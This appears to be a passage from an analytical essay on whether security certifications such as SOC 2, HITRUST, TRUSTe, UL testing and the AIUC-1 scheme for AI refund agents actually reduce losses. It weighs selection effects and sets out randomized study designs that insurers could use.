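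The effect of SOC 2 audits on breaches is hard to measure because vendors that buy them differ from vendors that don't. *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the audits as intended mainly for a company's corporate customers. A vendor with many large customers has the most reason to buy one and probably also has the most data worth stealing. Simply comparing breach rates between vendors with and without SOC 2 could therefore make the audits look useless even if they prevent breaches.

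HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) contains the figures most favourable to certification. This American certifier reports that 0.38% of the environments it had certified reported a breach in 2025, and compares this with surveys in which at least 40% of organisations had experienced one. But a certified environment may be one system inside a large company, while the surveys cover whole companies. One survey also counts failed attacks. HITRUST requires clients to report breaches, asks assessors about them and searches public sources, but it still relies largely on the clients' own reports.

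HITRUST also checked the 50 largest American healthcare breaches published in 2025 and found none in an environment it had certified. This is stronger evidence that certification predicts fewer breaches if certified environments are common. If they made up 5% of the environments at risk and were no safer than the rest, the chance of finding none among the 50 would be 8%. If they made up 2%, the chance would be 36%.

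Companies returning for HITRUST's mid-level assessment had half as many required corrections as the average company taking it. For the most demanding assessment, they had only 11% fewer. Companies may have improved between assessments, or the weakest may not have come back. HITRUST could find out by comparing each returning company's results with those from its first assessment.

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) offers better evidence of improvement. Auditors of public companies must test the information systems that matter for the accounts, whether or not the company cares about security. Liu studied improvements in auditing that were plausibly unrelated to the companies' own choices and found that they made data breaches less likely. This supports the idea that an outsider's scrutiny can prevent losses, although Liu studied financial audits rather than certification.

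### When the worse vendors apply

Selection can also work the other way, because a vendor with a poor product may want a certificate more than a vendor that customers already trust. This is another form of adverse selection, and a lenient certifier makes it worse.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. He used automated safety ratings that checked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit funded by the businesses it accredits, did not attract worse sites.

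TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal data, which is not exactly what Edelman's ratings measured. But a shopper who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would have been misled. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

The same thing could happen with refund agents. Suppose there are 900 sound vendors, each losing $10,000 a year, and 100 careless ones, each losing $100,000. 20% of the sound vendors apply for a certificate, compared with 60% of the careless ones, who need it more to win customers. Every sound applicant passes.

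| Share of careless applicants who pass | Certified vendors | Average loss, certified | Average loss, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 sound, 48 careless | $29,000 | $16,000 |
| 10% | 180 sound, 6 careless | $13,000 | $20,000 |

With the lenient test, an insurer that gave certified vendors a discount would be rewarding the riskier group. The test would have to reject two-thirds of careless applicants just to make the two groups equally risky. An insurer should therefore ask AIUC how many applicants passed, failed and withdrew.

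AIUC-1 may attract better vendors than TRUSTe did, because its audits and tests take more time and money. Large companies such as UiPath also have security teams to prepare for them. But large companies handle far more transactions than small vendors, so an insurer should compare losses per thousand refunds instead of losses per company.

### Electrical products and crash tests

AIUC's founders cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and car crash tests as models. Insurers founded UL in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for fire insurers, ran the laboratory with insurers' money and tested products such as wiring and insulation for fire risk. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy, which created the same conflict of interest that AIUC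 has with its vendors.

It is difficult to estimate how many fires UL prevented, because building codes, fuses and firefighting improved over the same decades. Insurers also couldn't easily compare otherwise identical cities with and without tested products. UL's survival and wide acceptance show that manufacturers and insurers found it useful, but this is weaker evidence than a measured fall in fires would be.

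Crash tests have a much better record of predicting losses. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. In 1995 it began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that covered part of the front, and rating them from good to poor. By its own analysis, drivers of cars rated good were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, and 74% less likely when the two cars hit each other head-on.

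The Institute usually buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't keep a bad model out of the test by not applying. Selection by drivers may remain, since careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars. Insurers could similarly open ordinary accounts with refund-agent vendors and test every popular agent in a shop they set up themselves. They would need the vendors' permission for hostile tests, and could publish the names of those that refused.

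Agents differ most from products like toasters and cars in how quickly they can change. A toaster sold in March has the same wiring in December, and UL's inspectors can visit the factory to check that new toasters match the tested sample. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The tested version of an agent may therefore be replaced before anyone can measure its losses. Researchers can study years of crashes in one car model, but if the refund vendor changed its language model every two months, each version would handle only about 27,000 refunds.

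Insurers can also learn from losses without certifying anything. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practices. They say this helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get. By pooling a few hundred claims involving refund agents, insurers might find that most losses came from one missing check, which a scheme owner could then add to its rubric.

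### A study that could tell the explanations apart

The strongest design would assign certification at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. Suppose several insurers together have 1,800 refund vendors asking for cover. They could run the study in this order:

1. Ask each vendor whether it plans to get certified in the coming year.
2. Have an outside firm test every agent, and hide the scores from vendors and underwriters until the end.
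3. Choose half the vendors at random and pay for their certification. Ask the rest to wait a year in exchange for a free certificate afterwards.
4. Record every vendor's losses per thousand refunds, including those of vendors that drop out.

The testers would have to tell a vendor immediately about any flaw that exposed customers' data. These disclosures would make the results slightly less clear, but the insurers could still make three comparisons.

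| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| All vendors offered certification against all those asked to wait | Improvement |
| Among those asked to wait, vendors that had planned to get certified against those that hadn't | Selection |
| Among those asked to wait, agents with good scores against agents with bad ones | Measurement |

The study needs so many vendors because serious losses are rare. If certification cut the yearly rate from 5% to 2.5%, the insurers would need about 900 vendors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer vendors if they also checked ordinary refunds. To detect a fall in wrong refunds from 1% to 0.5%, they would need to check about 4,700 refunds in each half if errors were independent, and more if each vendor's errors tend to cluster. Small errors may not predict a catastrophe, though, so the insurers would still need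 to count serious losses.

If insurers can't assign certificates at random, they can look for a rule that requires some vendors to get certified. For example, a large shopping platform might require AIUC-1 certification for every agent that handles more than 10,000 refunds a month. Researchers could compare losses at vendors just above and just below that line, before and after the rule. Agents are improving anyway, so without the vendors below the line, researchers might credit the certificate with a fall in losses that came from better models.

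An effect measured on 2026 agents might also be much smaller or larger two years later, so insurers would need to repeat the study.

AIUC could begin with a cheaper study comparing certified agents' test scores with their later losses. It already has test results for every agent it certifies, and the insurers it works with will have the claims on the policies they sell. Together they could report whether agents with worse scores went on to lose more per thousand transactions. The study would leave out agents that failed or never applied, so it couldn't establish whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones. An underwriter could still use the results to judge whether the difference between 2 and 40 successful attacks in 500 justifies a different premium.
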